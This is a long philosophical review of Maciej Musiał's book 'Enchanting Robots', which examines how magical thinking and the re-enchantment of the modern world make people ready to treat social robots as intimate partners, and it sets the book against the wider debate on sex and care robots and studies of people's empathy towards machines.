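# Maciej Musiał's "Enchanting Robots: Intimacy, Magic, and Technology" (2019)

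## The book and its argument in outline

*Enchanting Robots: Intimacy, Magic, and Technology* (2019) is a short philosophy book by Maciej Musiał, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland. It is about social robots, which are machines intended for social roles, and chiefly about those that people might love, sleep with or depend on for care. Musiał argues that such robots attract people as intimate partners because people think about them magically, treating a machine as a living being, often while knowing that it is a machine. He sees this as part of a wider re-enchantment, the return or continued presence of magical and spiritual ways of experiencing the world in modern societies.

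Palgrave Macmillan published the book as an e-book on 28 February 2019 and in hardcover on 8 March. It has 159 pages and belongs to Social and Cultural Studies of Robots and AI, a series whose editors are Teresa Heffernan, Cathrine Hasse and Kathleen Richardson. Richardson, an anthropologist, has written against sex robots and likened relationships with them to prostitution, whereas Musiał takes neither side in that dispute.

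### From intimacy to robots

Musiał studied intimacy before he turned to robots. In *Intimacy and Culture* (2011), he applied the Polish philosopher Jerzy Kmita's theory of culture to the "pure relationship", the sociologist Anthony Giddens's term for a bond that two people maintain only as long as each finds it satisfying. *Intimacy and modernity* (2013) compared two accounts of how modern life has changed intimacy. Giddens and the media scholar Brian McNair hold that it has made intimacy freer, while Ulrich Beck, Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, Eva Illouz and Arlie Russell Hochschild stress how far intimacy has come to depend on the market. Musiał treated the accounts as complementary and concluded that modernization is ambivalent. In 2015, he published a Polish-language monograph on changes in intimacy.

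Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) funded the next step through grant 2015/19/D/HS1/00965, with Musiał as principal investigator. In the project's description for the general public, he names two technologies, social robots and immersive online worlds such as Second Life, where some users marry people whose offline identity they do not know. On robots, he mentions plans to use them in nursing homes and a forecast by David Levy, an advocate of love and sex with robots, that the first legal marriage between a human and a robot will take place around 2050.

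Musiał was most puzzled that people treat robots as alive. His examples are soldiers who held a funeral for a mine-clearing robot, owners who feel guilty for overworking an automatic vacuum cleaner, and MIT experiments in which people's empathy towards robots was comparable to their empathy towards other people. He saw two possible explanations. The human brain may have evolved to respond to objects with certain features, which robots happen to have. Or the explanation may be cultural. Small children and members of what he called "primitive societies" are known for treating inanimate objects as living beings, which scholars count as an element of magical thinking.

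The cultural explanation has an odd consequence, which Musiał described for NCN. Robots come from science, the most refined product of rational thinking, yet dealing with them seems to bring back a way of thinking that scholars had classed as primitive and irrational. Musiał said this was not necessarily a regression, because magical thinking might be returning to make up for a loss. He even wondered whether Western people had become so rational that they were growing more like robots themselves. The description is a plan of work and presents all of this as conjecture, with a "maybe" in front of nearly every sentence. Its examples are meant to show that the puzzle is real, and they do not settle whether the cause lies in the brain or in culture.

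At a conference in 2016 Musiał stated the conjecture more precisely. He argued that empathy towards a robot requires first animating it, that is, taking it to be in some way alive. He then proposed, as a hypothesis, that this empathy involves magical thinking, which he described as typical of children, of members of "primitive" societies (his quotation marks) and of people with mental disorders. The inference depends heavily on the link between animating and magic, because if people can animate a robot without thinking magically, for instance through a perceptual reflex, their empathy towards it is not a sign of magical thinking.

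The book goes further by moving from empathy to intimacy and adding a claim about the whole culture in which these relations occur. Musiał later summarized the book in a paper with Malinowska, *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* (2022), which the same grant funded. The paper again presents the brain and culture as complementary explanations, much like the two accounts of intimacy in 2013.

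### What Weber meant by disenchantment

Re-enchantment presupposes an earlier disenchantment, an idea that comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture to students in Munich, Weber asked what the long growth of science and technology had changed in practice. He did not think that people now knew more about the things around them. A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea how the car gets moving, whereas the "savage", as Weber put it, knows far more about his own tools.

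Disenchantment is a change in belief. The passenger counts on the streetcar to run and assumes that anyone who wanted to know how it works could find out. Nobody supposes that a spirit drives it. More generally, people come to believe that "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation", without needing magic to control spirits or win them over. Weber thought this process had been going on in the West for millennia, and that science was both part of it and a driving force.

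Robots are an awkward case for this definition. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, like the streetcar passenger, cannot explain the machine but is sure that an engineer could. Yet some owners feel guilty about working it too hard. This does not refute Weber, because his definition covers only the certainty that calculation accounts for the machine, and a person can have that certainty and still feel sorry for it. Musiał and Malinowska describe this gap between the impression that the robot is alive and the knowledge that it is not. To argue from guilty owners to a re-enchanted West, Musiał therefore needs a wider notion of enchantment than the one Weber denied, one that includes how people feel and act as well as what they would say they believe.

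Weber had mixed feelings about disenchantment. He agreed with Tolstoy that science cannot tell anyone how to live, and he noticed that many young Germans wanted release from the intellect and craved "experience", religious or otherwise. He doubted that their way of seeking it would work, because consciously studying the irrational might bring about the opposite of what they wanted. People were therefore already reacting against disenchantment when Weber described it, and any claim that re-enchantment is recent has to take this into account.

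### Three premises and a double title

In the publisher's abstract Musiał packs the thesis into a single sentence: robots are enchanting humans "because humans are enchanting robots", and both processes belong to a significant re-enchantment of the "modern" world. Taken apart, the argument has three premises:

1. People come to see robots as possible intimate partners.
2. They can do so because they think about robots magically.
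3. This magical thinking is part of a re-enchantment of the modern West.

Magical thinking in this sense treats inanimate objects as alive and blurs the line between the real and the unreal, among other things. A mild example would be a child who tucks in a doll because it looks cold.

The title uses "enchanting" in two senses. As an adjective, it describes robots that charm people, which is the subject of the first premise. As a verb, it describes what people do to robots when they think of them as living beings, which is the subject of the second. The abstract connects the two with "because", so that robots charm people because people first think of them as living beings.

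Sue Smith's review of *Enchanting Robots*, on a blog of the medical publisher BMJ, also reports the reverse dependence, that humans can enchant robots only because they already think of robots as magical enough to enchant them. If both dependences hold, the attraction and the magical thinking reinforce each other. That is psychologically plausible, but it makes the causal claim harder to test, since finding the two together would not show which came first.

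Some of the three premises could also be true while others are false. If people took to robots as partners for reasons that involve no magic, such as loneliness or convenience, the first premise would be true and the second false. Or magical thinking might explain the attraction without being part of any historical shift, because people have always thought this way about dolls, ships and cars. The third premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns change over time. Musiał and Malinowska make the strong claim that magical thinking about robots is a symptom of a general increase in magical thinking in contemporary Western culture. Observations of how people treat robots today cannot establish such an increase without some comparison with the past or independent evidence of the same trend outside robotics.

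Smith's account of the book gives a weaker version of the premise, in which disenchantment never fully removed magic from Western society. This version is easier to defend, and it fits Weber's restless students. But it makes robots less important to the argument, because they would be only the newest objects of an old habit of magical thinking.

### How the chapters carry the argument

Chapter 1 is an introduction in which Musiał sets out the book's perspective, its main assumptions and the disciplines it draws on.

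Chapter 2, "Robots Enchanting Humans", deals with the first premise. Musiał reviews the debate in robot ethics about sex robots and care robots between "enthusiasts", who welcome intimate relationships with robots, and "skeptics", who think them dangerous. The contents list divides the material into the good of the individual user, with headings such as security, freedom and positive experiences, and the good of society, with headings such as objectification and isolation. According to the chapter's abstract, he ends by using the sociology of intimacy to explain the appeal of robots. He argues that people increasingly find one another problematic and nothing special, while they picture robots as having every human virtue and none of the flaws. His earlier work on love forms part of this explanation.

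Chapter 3, "Humans Enchanting Robots", addresses the second premise. According to Smith, it surveys anthropological, psychological and philosophical writing on magic from the later nineteenth century to the present. Its central concept is syncretism, a state of mind that does not distinguish self from non-self, or real from unreal. Musiał uses it to explain how people can empathize with robots and think of them as somehow alive.

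Musiał takes up the third premise in chapter 4, "Disenchanting and Re-enchanting in Modernity", where he turns to Weber. He ties disenchantment to secularization and rationalization, and treats re-enchantment as its complement. According to Smith, Musiał also concludes, drawing on the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, that rational and romantic attitudes towards technology are "two sides of the same modern coin". On that view, a culture can become more technical and more enchanted at once, and a funeral for a robot is less paradoxical than it looked in the grant description.

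Chapter 5, "In Lieu of a Conclusion: Where Will We Go from Here?", adds no premise to the argument. Musiał considers the meaning of life in a future of rampant automation, and the possibility that designing robots becomes a new eugenics once people recognize robots as persons.

### A stance of understanding

Musiał says at the outset that he will argue neither for nor against relationships between humans and machines. According to Smith, Musiał wants to understand how human thinking makes such relationships possible, and he asks of both enthusiasts and skeptics where their positions come from and where they might lead. The book differs in this from most of the literature covered in its second chapter, which is generally written to recommend something or to stop it.

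Musiał is neutral about robots but defends magical thinking. According to Smith, he is keen to dispel the idea that such thinking is merely primitive, childlike or regressive, and he faults modern rational thought for its tendency to exclude and objectify others. The two positions are consistent, since a reader could accept this defence and still oppose sex robots. But defending the habit of mind that makes robot lovers possible may well leave readers better disposed towards robot lovers, whatever Musiał intended.

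Musiał comes across as more worried in a press report than in the book. In *RoboLove*, written for the Polish Press Agency's science service, Szymon Zdziebłowski reports that Musiał "warns" that a world of robot rights and robot marriage may be closer than it seems, given that people already have feelings for vacuum cleaners, cars and electronic dogs. The verb is Zdziebłowski's, and Musiał's quoted words are milder. He says it is worth considering "whether it is the world we want". This is close to the book's final remark, where he asks readers to think about the futures they want, those they wish to avoid, and "where the futures may take us despite our wishes".

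Smith notes that Musiał relies on philosophy and on social and cultural studies, rather than science fiction or news reports, to explain magical thinking and its bearing on the desire for intimacy with technology. However, the reference list of chapter 2 includes a BBC item about a dating-app scam and tabloid stories about love dolls in Japan and a doll brothel in Paris.

Leaving out fiction is a more serious omission, because fiction may be one of the reasons people personify robots. Julie Carpenter, who studied soldiers' attachment to military robots, holds that science fiction and popular images of robots encourage it. Musiał and Malinowska themselves report that view, and they note that scholars of Japan give manga and anime a similar role there. A Westerner might warm to a real robot because they grew up with friendly film robots, and anyone who sets the films aside could easily attribute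 that warmth to re-enchantment.

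## Robots as intimate partners

By the time Musiał wrote *Enchanting Robots*, philosophers had been arguing about robot companions for more than fifteen years. According to the contents list, his second chapter sorts their arguments into effects on the user, including autonomy, and effects on society, including objectification, solipsism and isolation.

Enthusiasts and skeptics often appeal to the same good, such as autonomy, so this division does not separate the two camps. Developers of care robots hope that a machine that fetches, carries and opens doors will let frail older people live independently for longer. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow expect the opposite. In *In the hands of machines?* (2006), they point out that a housebound woman who tells the cleaner where to put an armchair exercises autonomy partly because another person gives her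 wish some weight, a form of recognition she could not get from a robot that moved the chair.

### A remedy for loneliness

In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), David Levy argues that people who want a partner but do not have one could get affection and sex from robots, and would be happier for it. Smith reports a broader version of this argument from Musiał's chapter, in which robots relieve loneliness and anxiety in people who struggle with intimacy and may also develop their capacity for empathy. A robot that trains people for human company succeeds if they eventually need it less, unlike a replacement for human company, which the owner is meant to keep.

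Levy is confident that robots will be good substitutes for human partners. Richardson (2016), in *Sex Robot Matters*, quotes him as expecting sex with robots to give owners "as much overall satisfaction" as clients get from human prostitutes. That is a modest standard for love, but Levy's argument does not need a higher one, because it hardly matters to someone who would otherwise have no partner that a loving human would be better.

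Sparrow and Sparrow reject this kind of comparison. They argue that asking older people whether they would prefer a robot carer to no carer misrepresents the choice, because a society could also pay for more human care. This is a good point about nursing homes, but it is weaker against Levy because no government can pay for someone to fall in love with a lonely person.

### The parallel with prostitution

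Kathleen Richardson bases her objection on Levy's own comparison between buying a sex robot and paying a prostitute. In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'* (2015), she argues that when someone pays for sex, only the buyer counts as a subject. The buyer need not consider what the seller feels. One client in a study she cites said, "I feel sorry for these girls but this is what I want". Richardson calls this objectification, which means denying another person's subjectivity by failing to recognize their experiences and feelings and using them as a thing.

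A robot has no feelings to ignore, so it cannot be objectified in this sense. Richardson is concerned for other people. She holds that machines reflect the social relations of their designers, and that a robot modelled on a prostitute will reinforce a habit of dealing with people without recognizing them as subjects.

A closely related worry is solipsism, which in this debate means living without treating others as separate minds with wishes of their own. In philosophy the word usually means the view that only one's own mind exists or can be known to exist. Rae Langton, whose *Sexual Solipsism* (2009) is among the chapter's references, connects the two ideas by asking whether treating things as people goes together with treating people as things. Solipsism in this sense differs from isolation, which means having little human contact, so someone with a busy social life could be a solipsist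 and a lonely robot owner might not be.

Richardson also disputes the hope that sex robots would reduce prostitution. She argues that vibrators and lifelike dolls have been on sale for years without reducing it, and cites figures showing that the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000. The rise counts against the idea that such products simply replace paid sex. But much else changed in that decade, and the figures cannot show what would have happened without the products.

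The philosophers Danaher, Earp and Sandberg gave the fullest reply to Richardson's proposed campaign against sex robots in *Should we campaign against sex robots?* (2017). They complain that she never settles what the campaign should aim to achieve. A ban on a technology for personal use needs a very strong justification, whereas asking manufacturers to consider some ethical issues needs little. They also find her account of sex work selective, citing research showing that a minority of clients commit violence and that regular clients and sex workers often respect each other.

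Danaher and colleagues' most useful point is that sex robots, unlike prostitutes, will not be persons for the foreseeable future. This helps the enthusiasts because there is no direct victim. But it also removes one of the best arguments against prohibition, since banning prostitution can drive sex workers into more dangerous conditions, while banning sex robots cannot harm the robots. Danaher and colleagues accept that this might favour a campaign against sex robots if the robots did little good and their use harmed real people.

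They doubt both conditions. Sex robots could give pleasure, offer some sexual experience to people who lack access to it because of a disability, or help couples whose desires do not match. As for harm to others, studies of pornography and sexual violence have mixed results, and nobody can yet tell whether robots would satisfy aggressive users or embolden them. Regulators could address objectionable designs. For example, the makers of the sex robot Roxxxy advertised a "Frigid Farah" personality that shows reluctance when the user makes advances. Danaher and colleagues suggest a rule could require every sex robot to signal consent.

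This is a strong case against a total ban, but it only partly answers Richardson's worry about empathy. A robot that always consents does not teach its owner to override a refusal, though the owner also never has to respect one. Danaher and colleagues acknowledge that a partner who is always willing raises other problems, and their conclusion allows for regulation.

### Affection as deception

Robert Sparrow's objection to companion robots applies even if they make their owners happy and harm nobody else. Sparrow's (2002) main example in *The March of the Robot Dogs* was AIBO, a plastic dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". AIBO could wag its tail and display six "emotions", and research enthusiasts proposed such robots as company for lonely older people.

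Sparrow thinks a real dog is good company because it has experiences of its own. It can share a walk with its owner and be glad when the owner comes home. AIBO has no experiences, so its owner can get the important benefits of a pet only by mistaking the robot, consciously or not, for something that feels. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that they breach it when they devote time and energy to a relationship that is in fact worthless. He judges designers more severely, holding that they act wrongly if they intend their customers to be deluded in this way, and perhaps even if they merely foresee it.

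Sparrow and Sparrow applied the argument to care. They write that most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. They compare robot affection to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user a convincing illusion of a better life. They think most of us would decline to live in it, even if we would feel happier inside. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) likewise judges a future of all-robot care by objective elements of welfare rather than by how happy the residents are, and calls it a dystopia.

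The weak point is the claim that owners must be deluded. Sparrow concedes that they will usually know that their pet is a robot, but concludes that if they still love it as they would an animal, they must subconsciously hold false beliefs. But people weep over characters in novels without believing, at any level, that the characters exist. Sparrow and Sparrow allow for pleasure without delusion, but liken it to enjoying an interesting view from a window and doubt that it would improve anyone's life much. Their argument assumes that attachment to a robot is more like a false belief than like absorption in a story, which is a question about psychology.

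Sparrow's objection also assumes that one can tell real affection from simulated affection. Musiał takes up that problem in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* (2023), which discusses a type of deception defined by John Danaher, one of Richardson's critics. Superficial state deception occurs when a robot signals that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. For example, a robot might greet its owner with "I missed you" when it is incapable of missing anyone. Danaher distinguishes this from cases where a robot gives false signals about the outside world or hides a capacity it has.

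As Musiał presents it, Danaher's test is based only on behaviour, including observable internal behaviour such as brain activity. Signals of affection are genuine if they are sufficiently complete and consistent. A robot that says loving things but never does the other things loving companions do would fail, while one whose conduct matched a devoted human's in every relevant respect would pass, whatever was going on inside it. Danaher later conceded that what goes on inside matters, but maintained that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of it.

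Musiał replies with a story about a couple. B treats A in every way that their culture regards as loving, and lie detectors and brain scans support B's sincerity. But B does not want to marry, so A decides that the love is not genuine. Suppose instead that B marries A and then becomes less affectionate, yet A now believes in B's love. Or suppose that the couple separate and B treats C exactly the same way, again refusing to marry, but C is convinced of B's love. According to Musiał, behaviour alone cannot settle these cases, because A and C must each interpret the refusal to marry before they can say whether anything is missing.

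Musiał answers the objection that A is wrong by arguing that, even if only one reading of B is correct, the explanation of the behaviour makes the difference. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, makes a similar point about moral status, arguing that Danaher's theory is strongest when it relies on inferring the best explanation of what a robot does. Musiał adds that similar behaviour is not necessary, since cultures and species express attachment in very different ways and a robot in love might behave like none of them. His principle therefore compares the best explanations of two beings' behaviour, and allows any relevant evidence, including what the designers intended.

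On that principle, a skeptic can say that AIBO wags its tail because Sony programmed it to look pleased, and that the signal is deceptive. Under Danaher's test, the skeptic could not appeal to Sony's intentions. Yet Musiał's principle does not specify which evidence is relevant or which explanation is best, and he describes it as an abstract frame that various approaches can fill in. He also leaves aside whether this kind of deception is wrong. His reply to Danaher is that facts about robots never settle the matter without interpretation, so asking what robots are always means asking "What are robots for us?"

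### Disenchanted with one another

Musiał explains differently why the appearance of affection might be enough. He thinks people have become disenchanted with one another, whom they see as troublesome and not unique, and imagine robots as free of human flaws. "Disenchanted" here has a more everyday sense than in Weber.

The complaint that human partners are troublesome makes a stronger case for robots than the complaint that they are not unique. An obliging machine is an obvious alternative to a troublesome partner, but a mass-produced one seems a strange choice for someone who wants a unique partner. Manufacturers have seen this difficulty. Sony claimed in its publicity that no two AIBOs were alike, because each developed according to how its owner treated it. Perhaps people want someone who is unique to them, which a customized robot could imitate.

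Musiał draws on the sociology of intimacy for the claim about humans, including work by Anthony Giddens and Eva Illouz. Giddens's pure relationship helps explain why human partners might come to seem both replaceable and risky, since in such a relationship both people know that either can leave. Illouz argues in *Why Love Hurts* (2012) that love itself has lost its enchantment. She says scientific accounts explain it away, ideals of equality make lovers monitor who gives what, and dating sites encourage them to compare candidates, so that a beloved who once seemed incomparable becomes one option among many.

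Both accounts make it plausible that intimacy has become harder, but they do not show that people would therefore prefer robots. In some ways they suggest the opposite, because the people they describe are disappointed in love but still want other people to love them. Giddens thought the pure relationship had democratic promise because two equals must negotiate it and either can refuse. A robot that cannot leave offers relief from that arrangement but not what makes it valuable. For Illouz, rejection hurts so much because people now look to love to confirm their worth. Being chosen by a machine that would have chosen any buyer does little to confirm it.

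Disappointed people also have other options, including friends, pets and living alone. To support the step to robots, one would want to know whether the people most disillusioned with human partners are also the most willing to take a robot, and whether loneliness alone would explain this. Zdziebłowski mentions surveys in which a significant percentage of respondents like the idea of having a sex robot. But happily married people can like the idea too, and liking it doesn't show whether someone would choose a robot over a human partner. Musiał also tells him that people see no significant difference between relationships with people and relationships with robots that merely simulate feelings. If he is right, Sparrow and Sparrow are wrong about what most people want, but the article gives no figures for his claim.

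The idea of human virtues without human flaws has a further problem. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that friends and pets hold our interest partly because they make demands that we did not choose and often find inconvenient. Designers know this, and have made robot pets that sulk when neglected. But a robot companion's chief selling point is that it needs little from its owner and can be switched off. If Sparrow and Sparrow are right, buyers who choose a robot to escape the trouble of other people may soon lose interest in it.

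## Magical thinking and the re-enchantment of the world

A wish for a partner without human flaws does not explain how anyone could find one in a machine. Musiał's answer is magical thinking.

### Syncretism, anthropomorphism and empathy

Musiał traces magical thinking to syncretism, a state of mind that, Smith reports, he also calls "non-alternativity". Most adults treat "alive" and "not alive" as alternatives, so a vacuum cleaner has to be one or the other. Someone in a syncretic state does not make this distinction, nor does he or she separate the real from the unreal or self from non-self. On this account, an owner can pity an overworked vacuum cleaner without having considered whether it is alive.

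Anthropomorphism differs from animating. Musiał and Malinowska define it as assigning human features to objects and animals, or interpreting their behaviour in terms of human emotions and mental states. An engineer who says that a laptop "thinks" the printer is offline is anthropomorphizing the laptop without being confused about what it is. Animating can also occur without anthropomorphism, as when someone treats a small crawling robot as a kind of beetle. Researchers use the word "empathy" for several things, including feeling what another feels and imagining oneself in another's situation. Musiał argued in 2016 that nobody can empathize with a robot without first animating it. In his account, magical thinking makes animating possible, which in turn makes empathy possible.

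The psychologist Eugene Subbotsky, on whose work Musiał and Malinowska draw, distinguishes magical thinking from magical belief in *The Ghost in the Machine*. Magical thinking, such as enjoying a fantasy novel, happens in imagination and contradicts nothing in science. Magical belief is the belief that magic has effects in the real world, as when someone fears a curse. Most robot owners plainly engage in magical thinking at times, but evidence of this does not show that they hold magical beliefs, which would be much more surprising.

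Musiał denies that magical thinking is primitive or useless. Early anthropologists such as James Frazer and Lucien Lévy-Bruhl treated magic as the irrational method of people who lacked science. But Bronislaw Malinowski found that Trobriand Islanders relied mainly on experience and technical knowledge to build canoes and grow crops, and used magic as well, as the sociologist Stef Aupers recounts in *The Force Is Great*. Magic and technical knowledge may therefore also coexist in a modern city.

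As for whether magical thinking is useful, Subbotsky and colleagues showed English children aged four and six clips from a Harry Potter film. One group saw scenes with magical effects, and the other saw scenes with the same characters and similar pace, action and emotional content, but no magic. The first group did better on most of the creativity tests that followed, and a second experiment with older children gave the same result. This is decent evidence that magical stories stimulate children's imagination, but it provides little evidence about whether adults benefit from animating machines.

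Musiał also separates magical thinking in people's direct interactions with robots from magical thinking in their thoughts and writing about robots. The second kind includes philosophical reflections, according to the publisher's abstract reproduced in the lib.ir library catalogue, so the book also examines how philosophers think about robots.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A perceptual reflex could explain why someone flinches when a robot falls over, but it could hardly explain a considered essay on robot love. But an essay that predicts conscious robots may just be a bad forecast. It is evidence of magical thinking only if its author confuses real robots with the ones people imagine.

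### Pleo, Cog and the soldiers' robots

Pleo is a toy dinosaur that cries and struggles when someone holds it upside down. Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert gave one to each of several groups, let them play with it for an hour, and then asked them to attack it with an axe. Everyone refused, even when Darling told each group that it could save its own Pleo by destroying another group's. She then threatened to have all the dinosaurs smashed, and one person volunteered. The volunteer hesitated for a long time before striking a Pleo, and the room fell silent.

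An hour of play was evidently enough to make people reluctant to destroy a robot, even one they had not played with. Their reasons are less clear, since many people would also hesitate to take an axe to a doll or a piano, especially with others watching. Repeating the exercise with a Pleo whose motors were switched off would help show how much of the reluctance came from the robot seeming alive.

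Sherry Turkle and colleagues studied what children believed about the humanoid robot Cog. Children who thought Cog was alive resisted every attempt to persuade them otherwise. When it malfunctioned, they said it was tired. After the researchers showed them how the robot worked and let them control its movements, some thought it more alive than before. This is evidence against the expectation that people will stop believing a robot is alive once they learn how it works. But nearly every theory predicts that children will treat objects as alive, so the result does not show that adults do the same or that the habit is spreading.

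Other children fit syncretism less well, because syncretism is supposed to involve no hesitation about whether something is alive. One described the robot Robovie as "half living, half not", and participants in Turkle's research called robots "alive enough". Someone who says this distinguishes living from non-living things but is unsure where to place the robot. The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues conclude that robots do not fit people's ordinary categories, which would make the hesitation a sensible response to a strange object.

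The military cases involve adults doing dangerous work. Soldiers who work with Packbot, a bomb-disposal robot, often refuse a newer model when theirs breaks down and insist on having the old one repaired. They hold funerals for destroyed robots, with a salvo of honour. According to Carpenter, some have refused orders that would damage a robot, even when refusing put people in danger. An operator steers Packbot remotely, so the attachment does not depend on an illusion that the machine makes its own decisions.

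A funeral is still weak evidence that the mourners think something has died. Soldiers may be honouring the robot for sparing them danger, or joking, or both. In *Modern Enchantment*, Cuthbertson (2024) uses the term "fluid enchantment" for cases where people engage with magical practices partially, ironically or playfully, without fully adhering to the beliefs behind them. This seems to describe a gun salute for a robot better than sincere animism or a plain joke does. Carpenter also stresses the soldiers' circumstances, including separation from their families and the constant risk of death. Few civilians live like this, so one cannot generalize from the funerals to Western culture as a whole.

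### Re-enchantment as compensation

In the fourth chapter, Musiał relates such behaviour to disenchantment, Weber's idea of a world that calculation can in principle master. He argues that disenchantment was never complete and that it provokes a reaction against itself. In their summary of the book, Musiał and Malinowska write that magical thinking is increasing in response to a growing lack of understanding, security and meaning.

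The first of these has an obvious connection with robots. An owner who doesn't understand the software can still roughly predict what the robot will do next by saying that it is tired or wants to go home. Insecurity might explain the soldiers' behaviour. It is harder to see why a lack of meaning in life would lead someone to pity a vacuum cleaner, and it could just as well lead them to religion, politics or a hobby.

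Aupers comes closest to observing this process directly. Between August and December 2001, Aupers interviewed about 20 "technopagans", most of them programmers and other computer specialists in Silicon Valley who combined their work with pagan spirituality. One was Mark Pesce, who developed an early language for three-dimensional graphics on the internet. Designing virtual reality led Pesce, who did not start out as a pagan, to see the world in magical terms. Another interviewee, Lorry Wood, could describe most of what goes on inside a PC, but not down to where "all the zeroes meet the ones", and called the rest "Magic!"

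Weber's streetcar passenger trusts that an expert could explain the streetcar, but Aupers's interviewees are the experts, and they say that nobody fully understands or controls the technology any more. Aupers concludes that rationalization produces re-enchantment by creating systems too opaque for anyone to master. This is the strongest support for Musiał's causal claim, because it provides a mechanism and people who describe it in their own lives. But Aupers chose these twenty technopagans strategically, to show that magic can thrive where theorists least expect it, so the interviews cannot show how common it is.

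Much of the wider evidence for magical thinking comes from the words people use. The sociologist William Stahl found explicitly magical vocabulary in 36 per cent of 175 *Time* articles about computers, but a journalist can call a programmer a wizard as a stock metaphor, without thinking magically. In *Better than the real world*, Aupers asks whether fantasy games leave the modern distinction between fact and fiction intact, and Musiał and Malinowska cite this work as evidence that players of online games blur it. However, players can be deeply absorbed in a world of spells and still distinguish it from reality.

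Musiał takes the pairing of rational and romantic attitudes to technology from Coeckelbergh, who develops it at length in *New Romantic Cyborgs* (2017). In a review, Andrew Pickering writes that the book shows romantics did not simply reject science. Ballooning and mesmerism fascinated them, and robots and smartphones can now inspire similar wonder. This makes Musiał's view that disenchantment and re-enchantment coexist in modernity more plausible.

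Coeckelbergh has reservations about enchantment. Pickering reports that Coeckelbergh accepts the criticism that romanticism is escapism, a flight from the grim facts of life, and then proposes to move beyond the opposition between humans and things. Among other things, he suggests bringing gods and spirits back into talk about technology, though he admits that this threatens to re-enchant the world. If the charge of escapism is right, a robot companion may distract a lonely person from the lack of companionship it is supposed to remedy.

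### Spells in the laboratory

Subbotsky's experiments are meant to show that rational adults believe in magic without admitting it. In one, British students and graduates watched an experimenter cast a spell on a box and then saw that a plastic card inside was badly damaged. The experimenter then proposed to repeat the spell with something of the participant's at risk. Twelve per cent refused when it was their driving licence and 50 per cent when it was their hand, and those in the second case said the spell might really hurt them.

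In another study, participants imagined a witch who offered to put a spell on their future. Of those offered a spell to make them rich and happy, 40 per cent declined. Everyone declined a spell that would make them a servant of the devil. When asked to advise an imaginary character, about half recommended declining, whichever spell it was. Subbotsky reasons that if people thought all spells equally ineffective, they should have found the bad one as acceptable as the good one.

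The hand experiment has a simpler explanation, at least in part. Participants had just seen something in the box wreck a card, so keeping their hands out was prudent whatever the cause. The witch study avoids this problem, but people may also refuse to serve the devil, even in imagination, because agreeing feels wrong.

Subbotsky's theory also makes it hard to disprove that people believe in magic. In another experiment, an object vanished from a box, and 75 per cent of participants later misremembered the order of events in a way that allowed for a trick, compared with 15 per cent when the object did not vanish. Subbotsky interprets this misremembering as a defence against magic. The participants may equally have misremembered because they were so sure that there had been a trick.

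These studies make it credible that educated adults can deny believing in magic and still act as if they believe in it, as Musiał's argument requires. But most of the studies concern spells, and none concerns robots. Subbotsky lists "animation magic", in which an inanimate object suddenly acquires spontaneity, but a robot moves because someone built it to move. People who treat it as alive could be mistaken about what kind of thing it is without supposing any violation of physical causality.

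### Evolution and culture

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer doubts that such behaviour involves magic. In Cognition and Culture's *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?* (2011), he discusses people who avoid drinking from a glass labelled "vomit" even when they know the water in it is clean. The usual conclusion is that they somehow believe the label contaminates the water. Boyer suggests instead that the word triggers a threat-detection system in the mind, which cannot register that the label is a game. Since nothing else in the mind favours either glass, this slight aversion decides the choice. On his account, no part of the person believes anything magical, and people who call it magic are explaining their choice afterwards.

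The same reasoning applies easily to robots. Musiał and Malinowska cite research in which people anthropomorphize robots more when the machines look human or move by themselves. They also cite neuroscientific studies in which people showed similar brain activity when watching someone abuse a robot and when watching someone abuse a person. A tendency to detect other agents quickly would have helped our ancestors recognize allies and avoid predators. On this view, Pleo's cries triggered that tendency, and the participants left the axe alone even though they did not think, magically or otherwise, that the robot was alive.

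In a reply to Boyer's post, Gordon Ingram suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Someone with only an aversion will drink from the badly labelled glass if it contains medicine they need, whereas someone who sincerely believes in bad magic may refuse. By this test, the Pleo volunteer seems to have overcome an aversion, because they used the axe once they had a good enough reason. The children who insisted that Cog was tired look more like believers. Soldiers who risked human lives to protect a robot are the hardest case for Boyer, although loyalty to valued equipment might also persist despite a good argument against it.

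Musiał and Malinowska answer the evolutionary objection by using biology to explain where the tendency to animate things comes from, and culture to explain why it is more common in some groups than in others. They accept that magical thinking probably has no cultural origin, since small children everywhere show it. But they add that biology alone cannot explain the variation, because people's values, motives and experiences affect how far they anthropomorphize a robot.

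This division is sensible, but it weakens the book's argument. If the tendency comes from evolution, then examples of people animating robots are no longer evidence for a cultural cause. Musiał needs differences between groups or periods that track disenchantment, and neither the Pleo experiment nor the Cog study compares cultures.

Japan is the obvious place to look for such a difference. Scholars speak of Japanese "techno-animism", a readiness to treat technology as alive, and trace it partly to Shinto, the indigenous religion in which kami, or spirits, inhabit everything. Jennifer Robertson and Yuji Sone also point to comics and animated films that present robots as friends, and to a style of modernization centred on technology. In its "Innovation 25" plan, for instance, the government looked to care robots rather than immigrant carers to deal with an ageing population.

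Comparative data do not clearly support this. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2005) surveyed Dutch, Chinese, German, Mexican, American and Japanese participants, and the Americans were the least negative about robots. Musiał and Malinowska criticize the study for equating culture with nationality. Most participants were students, and the Chinese group was living in the Netherlands. They are right that the study proves little, but this leaves the cultural explanation of Japan resting on interpretation, with no good measurement of whether Japanese people animate robots more than others do. A questionnaire about attitudes would not settle that anyway, since people can dislike a robot while treating it as alive.

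Even if the difference is real, Japan raises a problem for the theory of compensation. According to these scholars, animism survived modernization there and spread to new machines. If an unbroken tradition can produce warmth towards robots in Japan, it might do so in the West too, and magical thinking would not have to be explained as compensation for a loss.

### More magic than before?

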